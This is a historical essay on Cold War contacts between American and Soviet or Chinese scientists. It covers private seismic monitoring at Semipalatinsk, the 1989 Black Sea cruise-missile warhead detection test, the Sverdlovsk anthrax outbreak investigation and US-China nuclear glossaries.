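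In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow* (1997), Velikhov considered 1983 the committee's most important time. Early that year he discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM. In August the Soviet Union stopped testing such weapons and submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations. The American physicist von Hippel, who took part in many of these exchanges, believes that the talks helped persuade Moscow and that its draft drew a good deal on a model treaty by Garwin and a colleague. Both claims are plausible, and comparing the two texts could test the second. But in March President Reagan had announced his plan for missile defences, some of them in space, so Soviet leaders had a strong reason apart from the talks to want limits on space weapons.

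The same caution applies to von Hippel's larger claim that a committee of Soviet scientists under Velikhov helped persuade Gorbachev not to copy Reagan's programme and to plan cheap countermeasures instead. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) also reports that Velikhov sat on a Central Committee review that rejected a Soviet plan for orbiting interceptors around 1980 as too costly and vulnerable. Soviet experts had reached the main conclusion before CISAC first met with them.

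### Three stations in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined. It said the Soviet Union had probably broken the existing limit on the size of tests, and it wanted better verification of that limit before discussing a lower one.

That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that Moscow might let an outside group monitor its test site. Thomas Cochran already had a plan for this. He was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American group that worked on environmental law and arms control. Early in 1986 he wrote to the leaders of both countries asking to put seismometers, which record ground motion, near their test sites. The Soviet foreign ministry found the proposal unacceptable, and Cochran was ready to give up.

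Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists suggested trying the Soviet Academy instead. Sagdeev's delegation welcomed the idea at a meeting in Virginia in March. In April von Hippel joined a group of parliamentarians on a visit to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, where they exchanged polite statements. Von Hippel then went to see Velikhov, who first asked, "Do you have any good ideas?" They arranged a workshop in Moscow for May.

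Cochran presented his plan there on 22 May 1986, and the Academy and the NRDC signed an agreement within a week. Cochran (1987) recalled in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the Americans raised about $1 million in three weeks. Their seismologists had the first station working on 9 July. By the end of August the joint teams had three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. They later drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep in the granite to place better instruments away from surface noise.

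At first there were no Soviet tests to record. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet government insisted that the teams switch the stations off during each test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments and returned the day after the explosion. The American staff then had trouble getting back to the sites, so the stations were not operating about half the time that spring.

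Cochran argued that the project could work despite this restriction. The aim was to show that such stations could detect secret tests, and Soviet officials were now telling a private American group about official tests in advance. The stations could still record earthquakes, industrial blasts, American tests in Nevada and the background noise that limits what any network can detect. In September 1987 the two teams also set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons near the test site. A station 255 kilometres away clearly picked up one 10-ton blast, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time.

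### From a wave to a yield

An underground explosion compresses the rock around it and sends out a wave that travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. A seismologist measures the largest swing in the recording, *A*, and the time taken by one cycle, *T*. The magnitude is then

*m* = log(*A* ÷ *T*) + *C*,

where *C* corrects for distance. Earlier explosions of known size give the relation between the magnitude and the yield *q*, in kilotons:

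*m* = *a* + *b* log *q* + bias.

Most of the argument between the two governments was about the bias. The Americans had worked out the formula mainly from their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site absorbs much of the wave. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so an explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal abroad. American scientists had seen the effect in 1965, when they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska and got an estimate of 300 kilotons.

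Suppose that *b* is 0.75 (the real American figure was secret) and that the Kazakh rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude. Without a correction, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10 to the power 0.3 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.5, so a 120-kiloton test appears to be 300 kilotons. Correcting for only half the bias still gives an estimate of about 190 kilotons.

The difference mattered because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries said they were observing it, although the US Senate had not approved it. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that in 1977 a US Air Force review panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet bombs. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Neither van der Vink nor Paine was neutral, since Paine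 worked for the NRDC and van der Vink for a university consortium that ran later stations in the Soviet Union. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment agreed with them on the evidence. The *Executive Summary* of its 1988 study reports that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the limit, which is what random error would produce. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it.

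Calibration removes the bias. Ideally, one side measures the seismic signal from an explosion of known yield at the other's test site. The private project offered an easier substitute that did not require recording any Soviet test. The US government knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada, so recordings of them at the Kazakh stations would show how much a wave weakens between the two places. A wave weakens by the same amount in either direction, so the result would also apply to waves travelling from Kazakhstan to Nevada.

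Combining independent types of seismic wave reduces random error. If each type alone gives the yield to within a factor of 2, then *n* types together give it to within a factor of 2 to the power 1 ÷ √*n*, which is about 1.6 for two types and 1.5 for three. Stations inside the country help because one of the most useful waves travels through the Earth's crust and fades before it reaches distant instruments.

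Even so, the stations could not settle the whole argument about a test ban. The Office of Technology Assessment found wide agreement that seismologists could monitor a limit of 10 kilotons, but no convincing evidence that they could reliably identify explosions below 1 or 2 kilotons if the other side muffled them by setting them off in a large cavity.

### How Washington responded

The administration granted an export licence for the first instruments in little more than a week, but in September 1986 it delayed visas for five Soviet seismologists who wanted to visit the United States. It then said they could visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American government's preferred way of measuring yields. Moscow refused, and the visitors chose the sites in California from slides, maps and rock samples.

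CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does so gives the yield. For large tests, the method is accurate to about 30 percent if the crew knows exactly where the bomb and cable are. A one-metre error in the distance between them changes the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons. The host must announce the test and let foreigners in, so the method cannot detect a secret test.

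Some officials saw an advantage in working on techniques that were irrelevant to a total ban on nuclear tests. Frank Gaffney, who had handled nuclear arms control at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that the more time governments spent on such techniques, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for a ban. The White House also rejected a proposal from members of Congress in 1987 for twelve government seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there.

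In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that Washington had insisted on CORRTEX and Moscow on seismic measurement. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, scientists from each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. The first result was awkward for the Americans because their preferred method, CORRTEX, reportedly put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismologists put it at 140, within the limit.

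New protocols in 1990 allowed both methods. The Senate consented to the treaty that September, sixteen years after the signing, and it came into force in December.

The private scientists deserve little credit for the official experiment. The White House called it an American initiative in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), and Reagan had earlier invited Soviet experts to watch CORRTEX in use. A Soviet foreign ministry official later told Paine that, after the moratorium failed, negotiators mainly wanted "not to offend" the administration because they hoped for agreements on bigger weapons.

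However, two of the private project's sites were later named in the treaty's protocol. Under a second agreement, the NRDC and the Academy had moved their stations and added new sites, including Arti and Obninsk. In 1988 American universities and the US Geological Survey took over the work with government money. Cochran told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990) that the protocol named three seismic stations for American measurements, including Arti and Obninsk. The White House had refused a similar network in 1987, so it probably would not have had those stations ready by 1990 without the private work.

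The project also affected Congress. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first recording on the floor of the House, which voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union continued its own halt. This did not become law, and Congress imposed a moratorium only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The moratorium allowed a limited number of further tests and required testing to end in 1996. Soviet testing at Semipalatinsk had ended in 1989, after two explosions leaked radioactive material and thousands of people in Kazakhstan protested, and the leaks and protests did more to close the site than the seismologists had.

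### A warhead on the Black Sea

Velikhov and Cochran then turned to ship-based nuclear cruise missiles, which were holding up the negotiations on long-range weapons. These missiles are small, and a nuclear one can look exactly like a conventional one. Soviet scientists disagreed about whether instruments could tell them apart from a distance. One academician had claimed that a detector could find a warhead kilometres away. A joint group under Sagdeev and von Hippel calculated a detection range of tens of metres.

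On 5 July 1989 they tested this on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta with one nuclear missile aboard. The teams brought seven kinds of detector, and the most informative results were these:

| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium gamma-ray detector | On the launch tube, about 0.7 metres from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detectors on two helicopters | About 30 and 80 metres from the ship | Found a source at the correct launcher on both passes |
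| Large Soviet gamma-ray detector on a second ship | Alongside the cruiser | Registered the cruiser but, in the Americans' view, not the warhead |
| Soviet gamma-ray telescope on a truck | On shore | Found nothing; its operators said it had worked at about 12 metres in port |

The germanium detector measures the energy of each gamma ray, which reveals the material that emitted it. It recorded 393 rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) estimated that the detector could have identified the materials from about 4 metres above the warhead, but that its range from the side was as little as 1.5 metres for the uranium.

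The helicopters could detect neutrons from farther away. On the nearer pass, their instrument counted 6.9 neutrons a second above background at the launcher, against a detection threshold of 2.5. On the farther pass it counted 2.9, just above the threshold of 2.7. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, disclosed that the Soviet Navy had already used the system in 1978 and 1979 to look for nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean.

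Inspectors could therefore check whether a particular launch tube held an ordinary, unshielded warhead, and a helicopter could survey a cooperative ship in a couple of minutes. Neither method could rule out a warhead hidden elsewhere on board, because a crew could surround it with heavy metal or store it near a reactor. Fetter and colleagues thought, however, that inspectors could find shielding in a launch tube by looking or with simple tests.

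The experiment also gave away more than its organisers had expected. The American team concluded that such a short measurement would not reveal sensitive details of the design. But Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, says he later heard that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had compared the readings with a library of American designs and worked out the general type of warhead. He thought this did not harm Soviet security, but it shows that a rival who already knows a lot can learn more from a shared measurement than the people who take it. Joint tests of AI models face the same problem.

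Policy later changed without the kind of verification that the experiment had tested. In September 1989 the two governments set the cruise missile question aside to finish the rest of the treaty. When Cochran suggested that both navies move their short-range nuclear weapons ashore, General Colin Powell, the highest-ranking American military officer, wrote back that no effective verification existed and that the idea did not suit naval operations. Then, in September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the US Navy would take such weapons off its ships, and Gorbachev followed a week later. Neither leader asked for inspections. A coup had failed in Moscow five weeks before Bush spoke, and worry about who controlled Soviet weapons explains his timing far better than a gamma-ray reading from two years earlier.

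### The weapons laboratories in the 1990s

After the Soviet Union collapsed, protecting its nuclear material from theft became a more urgent job. Russia held hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, often in buildings with weak locks and paper records. The Soviet system had relied on closed cities and the secret police to stop theft, and both were becoming less effective.

American and Russian weapons scientists already knew one another from the 1988 experiment. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, begins its history of their cooperation with that experiment. In February 1992 the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits. From 1994 American laboratories worked directly with Russian institutes to install fences, alarms, radiation detectors at exits and computerised accounts of nuclear material. The Kurchatov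 Institute in Moscow, which Velikhov ran, was among the first institutes to take part. The US government paid for most of this work.

This is a clearer case of changed practice than anything in the 1980s. Russian managers adopted the American idea of guarding and counting material on the assumption that an employee might steal it. Money was a major reason, because institutes that could hardly pay their staff had good reason to accept American equipment whether or not they shared the Americans' view of the danger.

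The cooperation ended because the political relationship that supported it broke down. Russia became richer and disliked both its status as an aid recipient and American demands to see sensitive buildings. In 2013 the main legal agreement expired, and a narrower one replaced it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US government suspended much of its nuclear cooperation, and at the end of that year Moscow told the Americans it would accept no more help securing its sites. The fences and detectors stayed, but the visits stopped, so outsiders now have little means of knowing how well the Russians maintain the equipment.

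### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

Gorbachev already wanted a test ban when Cochran's team arrived. He had announced the moratorium almost a year earlier and said verification would be no obstacle. Even the offer to admit foreign seismologists came from Moscow, through Velikhov. Some of the people who went were wary. One seismologist told the Los Angeles Times (*UC San Diego Seismologists*) that he strongly suspected the Soviets of having reasons "other than just scientific".

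The Party's records support his account. On 9 July 1986, the day the first station began to work, the leadership adopted a resolution supporting the scientists' agreement (CPSU Central Committee, *CPSU CC Resolution*, 1986). The resolution was based on a memo from six senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers. The leaders ordered the propaganda department to publicise "the Soviet Union's new move" through an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and television pictures of the American scientists.

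However, a government can exploit a project for propaganda without having thought of it or even wanted it. The foreign ministry had turned Cochran down a few months before. Von Hippel and colleagues report strong opposition in the Politburo, the Party's top committee, to opening the site without any American concession. The formal resolution came six weeks after Velikhov had signed, although Cochran says Velikhov already had government approval for the basic idea. The ministry and the Academy received much the same proposal in the same months under the same leader, but only the Academy, whose members had spent years talking to Americans, accepted it. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history offers, though the Academy also had less to lose than the ministry.

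Gorbachev was essential. CISAC had been meeting Velikhov since the early 1980s, but the test site stayed closed until Gorbachev took power. Yuli Khariton, the senior Soviet weapons designer, later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had also overruled him to supply the warhead for the Black Sea experiment. Contact alone had not been enough, but a sympathetic leader still needed someone to give him a workable plan and foreigners ready to carry it out at short notice.

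Brooks and Wohlforth would look for the cause of the change in Soviet policy in economic decline and in the added pressure from changes in how the world economy organised production. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, points out that in their account Soviet leaders began to worry seriously about decline only in the early 1980s, which would explain why policy changed soon afterwards and not in the 1970s.

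English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence* that Brooks and Wohlforth favoured material causes so heavily that they shut out others, especially the reformers around Gorbachev. They answered that he had misunderstood their research design. Suri (2024) takes a middle position in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, arguing that any persuasive account needs both the leaders and the economic and social forces.

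The two explanations for the seismic project are more compatible than they sound. A poorer Soviet Union had good reason to want fewer weapons, and admitting twenty Americans with seismometers would have been an easy way to show that it was serious. But economic pressure does not explain why the signal took this form, or why it came in the summer of 1986. The scientists very probably did not make Gorbachev want a test ban, but they probably did bring foreign instruments to Semipalatinsk earlier than official negotiators would have. That meets the definition of transmission, though only for one practice at one site.

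Von Hippel, one of the participants, thinks the stations also had a big political impact because they showed, before the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, that the Soviet government would accept monitoring on its territory. They may have helped, but at an official conference in Stockholm in September 1986, Soviet officials also accepted inspections of military exercises. The stations were therefore one sign among several of a decision that Gorbachev was already making.

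A forum that Velikhov organised in Moscow in February 1987 is harder to dismiss. According to von Hippel and colleagues, planning for it put heavy pressure on the Politburo to let Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist, return from internal exile. At the forum, Sakharov argued that the Soviet Union should stop insisting on limits to American missile defences as a condition for deep nuclear cuts, as Velikhov and Sagdeev had already told Gorbachev in private. The Politburo dropped the condition, and von Hippel and colleagues think that Sakharov's public case helped. If they are right, the foreign scientists influenced Soviet policy that month mainly as an audience that the leadership did not want to disappoint.

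## Why did scientists' contacts fail to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme?

Biologists campaigned against germ weapons for decades, and some of their meetings with Soviet colleagues took place while the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme any country has built. Pugwash took up the subject in August 1959, when 26 people from East and West met to discuss chemical and biological warfare. They called for an end to official secrecy in microbiology and warned that inspecting for such weapons seemed "incomparably more difficult" than inspecting for atomic ones.

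Perry Robinson (1998), a long-standing participant in Pugwash, writes in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* that Pugwash set up a study group in 1964 to design an inspection scheme for biological weapons and test it in a few European countries. A new research institute in Stockholm took over the work and sponsored trial inspections.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was on the group's steering committee. At a Pugwash meeting in Czechoslovakia in May 1967, he introduced his Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger to serious thinking about controlling biological weapons. Perry Robinson considers Kissinger the main influence on President Nixon's November 1969 decision to give up the American programme. But as Harvard colleagues, Meselson and Kissinger hardly needed an East-West conference to talk to each other, and they influenced the American government, not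 the Soviet one.

Britain began proposing a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that American and Soviet negotiators deleted the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. Scientists had offered governments both a norm and some early work on how to verify compliance, but governments adopted only the norm.

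### A weapons programme inside a drug agency

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its weapons programme, which dated from 1928. The programme came to include 40 to 50 sites and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven of its plants were meant for wartime production, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The programme became illegal in 1975, when the Convention came into force.

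Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which was nominally civilian. Alibek, its first deputy chief, describes it in *Biohazard* as a state pharmaceutical agency whose main job was to develop and produce weapons. He lists the Soviet Academy of Sciences among the institutions that took part.

Leitenberg names a small group of senior Academy scientists among those who kept the programme going, the best known being Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Soviet biology had fallen behind and that its leaders chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. They could offer the armed forces bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. This episode fits well with Haas's account of how experts persuade officials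 who are unfamiliar with a field, except that these experts were arguing for weapons.

American technical knowledge reached the Soviet programme more easily than the norm against biological weapons did. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work visible in the American programme before 1969. The US military had also published technical details of its biological bomblets, which the Soviet Union apparently copied.

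American deception is one possible explanation for the Soviet decision. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception early in 1971, and it stopped by the middle of the year. A Soviet leader who believed the messages would have thought the treaty was a trick, whatever American biologists told their Soviet colleagues. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the messages had no effect on the decision. The Party papers he cites don't mention the messages, but they date from 1986 onwards and are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971.

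### The tainted-meat story

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people, 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat, or by breathing in spores, the tough dormant form of the bacterium. In early 1980, the Western press carried émigré reports of an explosion at Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten illegally sold meat from sick animals.

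The CIA asked Meselson to examine its evidence on the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. He doubted the agency's view that spores had escaped, because its sources were mostly second-hand and an American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). Meselson also helped to discredit American officials' claim that Soviet allies had used toxins in South-East Asia, which probably made him trust the anthrax allegation even less.

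In 1986 Meselson asked again to meet Soviet experts, this time through the secretary-general of Pugwash. That August he spent several days in Moscow with four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. In October a National Academy of Sciences group under Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist, heard much the same account. In April 1988 three Soviet physicians presented it to more than 200 American scientists and officials in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

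According to the account, a plant near the city had made a 29-ton batch of bone meal without sterilising it properly. Livestock ate it and fell ill, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat. The account listed 96 anthrax cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths. Almost a third of the patients with the intestinal form worked at one ceramics factory, where infected beef had been sold. The physicians also showed colour slides of damaged intestines from the autopsies.

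Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called the Soviet explanation that the outbreak was food-borne plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. Anthrax was common in the region's livestock, and doctors can hardly tell the airborne disease from the food-borne one by symptoms alone. The timing also seemed to support the Soviet explanation, because new patients kept appearing for six weeks, while the standard estimate was that people fell ill two to six days after inhaling spores. American intelligence analysts also had difficulty explaining the late cases, and supposed that the cloud of spores had infected cattle whose meat caused the later deaths. Meselson still wanted more data, but in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

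Lederberg was at least as confident. On 12 October, Lederberg (1986) wrote that he had "very little doubt" the doctors were describing their own experience of an epidemic of intestinal anthrax. A second memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (1986), calls the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and advises Washington to stop insisting that the epidemic was important evidence of a violation. In November, Lederberg (1986) sent his impressions to the general in charge of the US Army's medical research. But he never claimed that the meeting had cleared the military site, which he called the central question, and he suggested asking Moscow to allow some form of inspection there.

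Some American officials thought the bad-meat story did not fit the Soviets' own statistics. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memo to the deputy head of the CIA, noted that two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. He thought this looked more like an accident that exposed people at work than families eating bad meat. The Soviet physicians said that families saved scarce meat for whoever did the heaviest labour. The household figure had also changed since 1986, when one of the same physicians told Lederberg that perhaps ten families had more than one case.

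Einsel was right about the cause, but the Pentagon pamphlet attached to his memo was unreliable about the scale. It described an explosion that released up to 10 kilograms of spores and cited reports of at least 1,000 cases.

### Why sincere witnesses misled their colleagues

Many of the Soviet scientists who met the Americans knew very little about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Minutes by the National Academy of Sciences (1986) record that some Soviet delegates had learned of it only when officials briefed them for the meeting. Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated the patients, told Lederberg that she had known nothing about the pattern of cases until Meselson's visit that August. She probably believed what she said about her patients.

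Others in the Academy knew much more. The October meeting took place at Ovchinnikov's institute, although he was abroad and sent his regrets. A Defence Ministry representative sat through it without speaking.

Evgeny Sverdlov, who led the Soviet delegation, told the meeting that he valued personal contact. If he were often in touch with Alexander Rich, one of the American biologists, he could discount an accusation that Rich was developing biological weapons. Lederberg, reasoning similarly, had "no doubt" that the overwhelming majority of Soviet biomedical scientists abhorred biological warfare, and thought they would support the Convention if given the chance. He may well have been right about the majority, but most of them knew nothing of the programme and had no say over it, so their views were not evidence of what the state was doing.

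The doctors' sincerity was very weak evidence about the cause of the outbreak, because a doctor who believes a false story tells it as convincingly as a true one. By contrast, readings from the seismometers that had started recording in Kazakhstan that July did not depend on what their Soviet hosts believed.

The Soviet government also chose the witnesses. In the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*, Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, says he and his colleagues knew at once that the meat story was "utter nonsense", because the pattern and timing of cases pointed to a single airborne release. The KGB took medical records from his office, and the Americans who came to Moscow in 1986 heard only from physicians based there.

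Friendly contact could also have helped the weapons programme by giving it access to American technology. At the October meeting Andrei Mirzabekov, a Soviet molecular biologist, said that Washington could take a first step towards confidence by relaxing its limits on Soviet access to biotechnology and genetic engineering. He may have been sincere, but Biopreparat needed the same technology, and the Americans had no way of knowing where it would end up.

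### A defector and a map

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme from the inside. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close it, up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Leitenberg cites Politburo documents showing that he knew about it. Official diplomacy, even backed by a defector's testimony, therefore did no better than the scientists' contacts.

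The documents also show that in November 1986, a month after Lederberg's visit, officials were discussing whether to destroy the weapons stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme. Nothing in Leitenberg's account connects this discussion to the visit. A more likely reason is that the members of the Convention had agreed that September to declare some of their laboratories, and a programme without stockpiles is easier to hide.

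Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak. As Russia's president, he told President Bush in February 1992 that an accident at a biological weapons site had caused it. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted a military cause. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), he said he had kept quiet until then because "nobody has asked me about it".

Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and went back in August 1993. Local pathologists had kept notes and specimens from 42 autopsies. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that these showed the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. The team then set out to find where the spores had come from, and when.

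*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identifies 77 patients, of whom 66 died. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists, and interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of the dead.

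The investigators knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and they mapped where each of the 66 had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

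Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the release, because they had attended army reservist classes, which began on Monday 2 April, at a base beside Compound 19. The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the airport's readings showed wind from that direction.

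A single release on 2 April meant that people had fallen ill up to six weeks after inhaling spores, most often after nine or ten days. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, so the timing, which had seemed to favour the meat explanation, was also consistent with an airborne release. The ceramics factory was also in the strip, which explained its cluster of cases without infected beef. The study could not explain why none of the patients was younger than 24.

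The team also estimated how much had escaped. In one room at the factory, about 2 percent of 450 workers caught anthrax. If *M* is the dose that kills half the people exposed, a standard dose-response curve gives the dose that kills 2 percent as

*M* × 10^(−2.05 ÷ 0.7).

The most susceptible 2 percent lie 2.05 standard deviations below the average, and the 0.7 comes from experiments on more than 1,200 monkeys. With *M* at 8,000 spores, the answer is about nine spores. A model of the cloud's spread implied that each worker inhaled roughly two of every billion spores released, so about 4 billion had escaped, weighing a few milligrams. Less favourable assumptions gave 150 times as many, or nearly a gram.

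American weapons specialists thought this estimate absurdly low and argued that pounds of spores had been released. The amount matters because the Convention allows defensive research, which could explain a few milligrams but hardly several pounds. Alibek said that Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale, and told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Meselson and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be learned" what the site had been doing.

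### Did the contacts help to expose the truth?

Defenders of the contacts can reply that Meselson's persistence led to the 1994 study that disproved the Soviet story. Yampolskaya, whom he had met in Moscow in 1986, co-wrote it. The Soviet deputy health minister who had been in charge during the outbreak supplied documents on the livestock deaths. Strangers would have found it much harder to get this help, so the contacts of the 1980s deserve some credit for the study.

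But Meselson had first asked to investigate years earlier, and reached the city only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. By then Russian journalists had spent two years questioning the official account, and Yeltsin had admitted a military cause. The study established how people had caught anthrax in 1979, but it did not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Pasechnik and later defectors exposed the programme itself. The earlier meetings had led two of America's most respected biologists to vouch for a false account.

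Exposing the programme did not end it quickly. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military biological sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. American and European aid to convert Biopreparat's laboratories to civilian use worked better, because it brought foreigners into the buildings, where they could see the change. Three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, according to Leitenberg.

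## What came of the contacts between American and Chinese nuclear scientists?

China took little part in the exchanges between American and Soviet scientists. It built its bomb alone after the Soviet Union withdrew its help in the late 1950s, and its weapons scientists met hardly any Americans until diplomatic relations resumed in 1979. American and Chinese academies then began a dialogue that still exists, and the two countries' weapons laboratories ran a programme that lasted about four years.

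CISAC, the American academy committee that met Velikhov's group, opened the dialogue in 1988. Its partner is the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, part of a nominally private peace association. Participants on both sides were close to their own governments. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who once chaired CISAC, had advised three presidents, and Hu Side, a Chinese participant, had run China's nuclear weapons laboratory.

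The two groups talked for twenty years about arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons, nuclear energy and regional security. They then published the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), with about 1,000 terms. Translation had been an obstacle. For example, the usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, can also suggest threatening someone into compliance, so an American who praised deterrence could sound as if he were defending blackmail.

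The National Academies say this work led to an official glossary that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France presented in 2015. The Academies are crediting their own project, but the claim is plausible because China led the official drafting group and Chinese experts already had an agreed text in two of the languages. If the claim is right, a private channel gave governments a ready-made proposal.

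A shared vocabulary did not bring the two countries' policies closer. In 2020, Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, reviewed several semi-official nuclear dialogues with China and found that they had improved understanding of terms and doctrines but had produced no lasting change in policy and done little to reduce mistrust. Two governments can agree on what "no first use" means and still disagree about whether to believe a pledge to follow it. China has since expanded its arsenal to perhaps 600 warheads and refused to join arms control talks with Washington and Moscow. The same two groups are now compiling the National Academies' *An English-Chinese Chinese-English Glossary of Cybersecurity Terms*.

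### How the weapons laboratories began to cooperate

The laboratory contacts began almost by accident, at a dinner in Washington in January 1979 that Hecker (2026) describes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Harold Agnew, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told a Chinese physicist that his own field was "defense science", not knowing that the man had led the experimental work on China's bomb. An invitation followed through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with discreet ties to the weapons programme. In 1982 Agnew walked through the tunnels at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

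These visits took place partly because Americans wanted to learn about China's nuclear programme. Three of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur in 1990 had links to intelligence analysis. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) say in *The Cox Committee Report* that the contacts of the 1980s were meant to teach the United States about a programme it hardly knew.

By 1994, Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, was helping Russian laboratories guard their nuclear material and wanted to know whether China had a similar problem. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian centre near Beijing, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent".

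That July, the State Department asked for exchanges on arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In January 1995 the directors of three American weapons laboratories proposed a programme to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The academy accepted.

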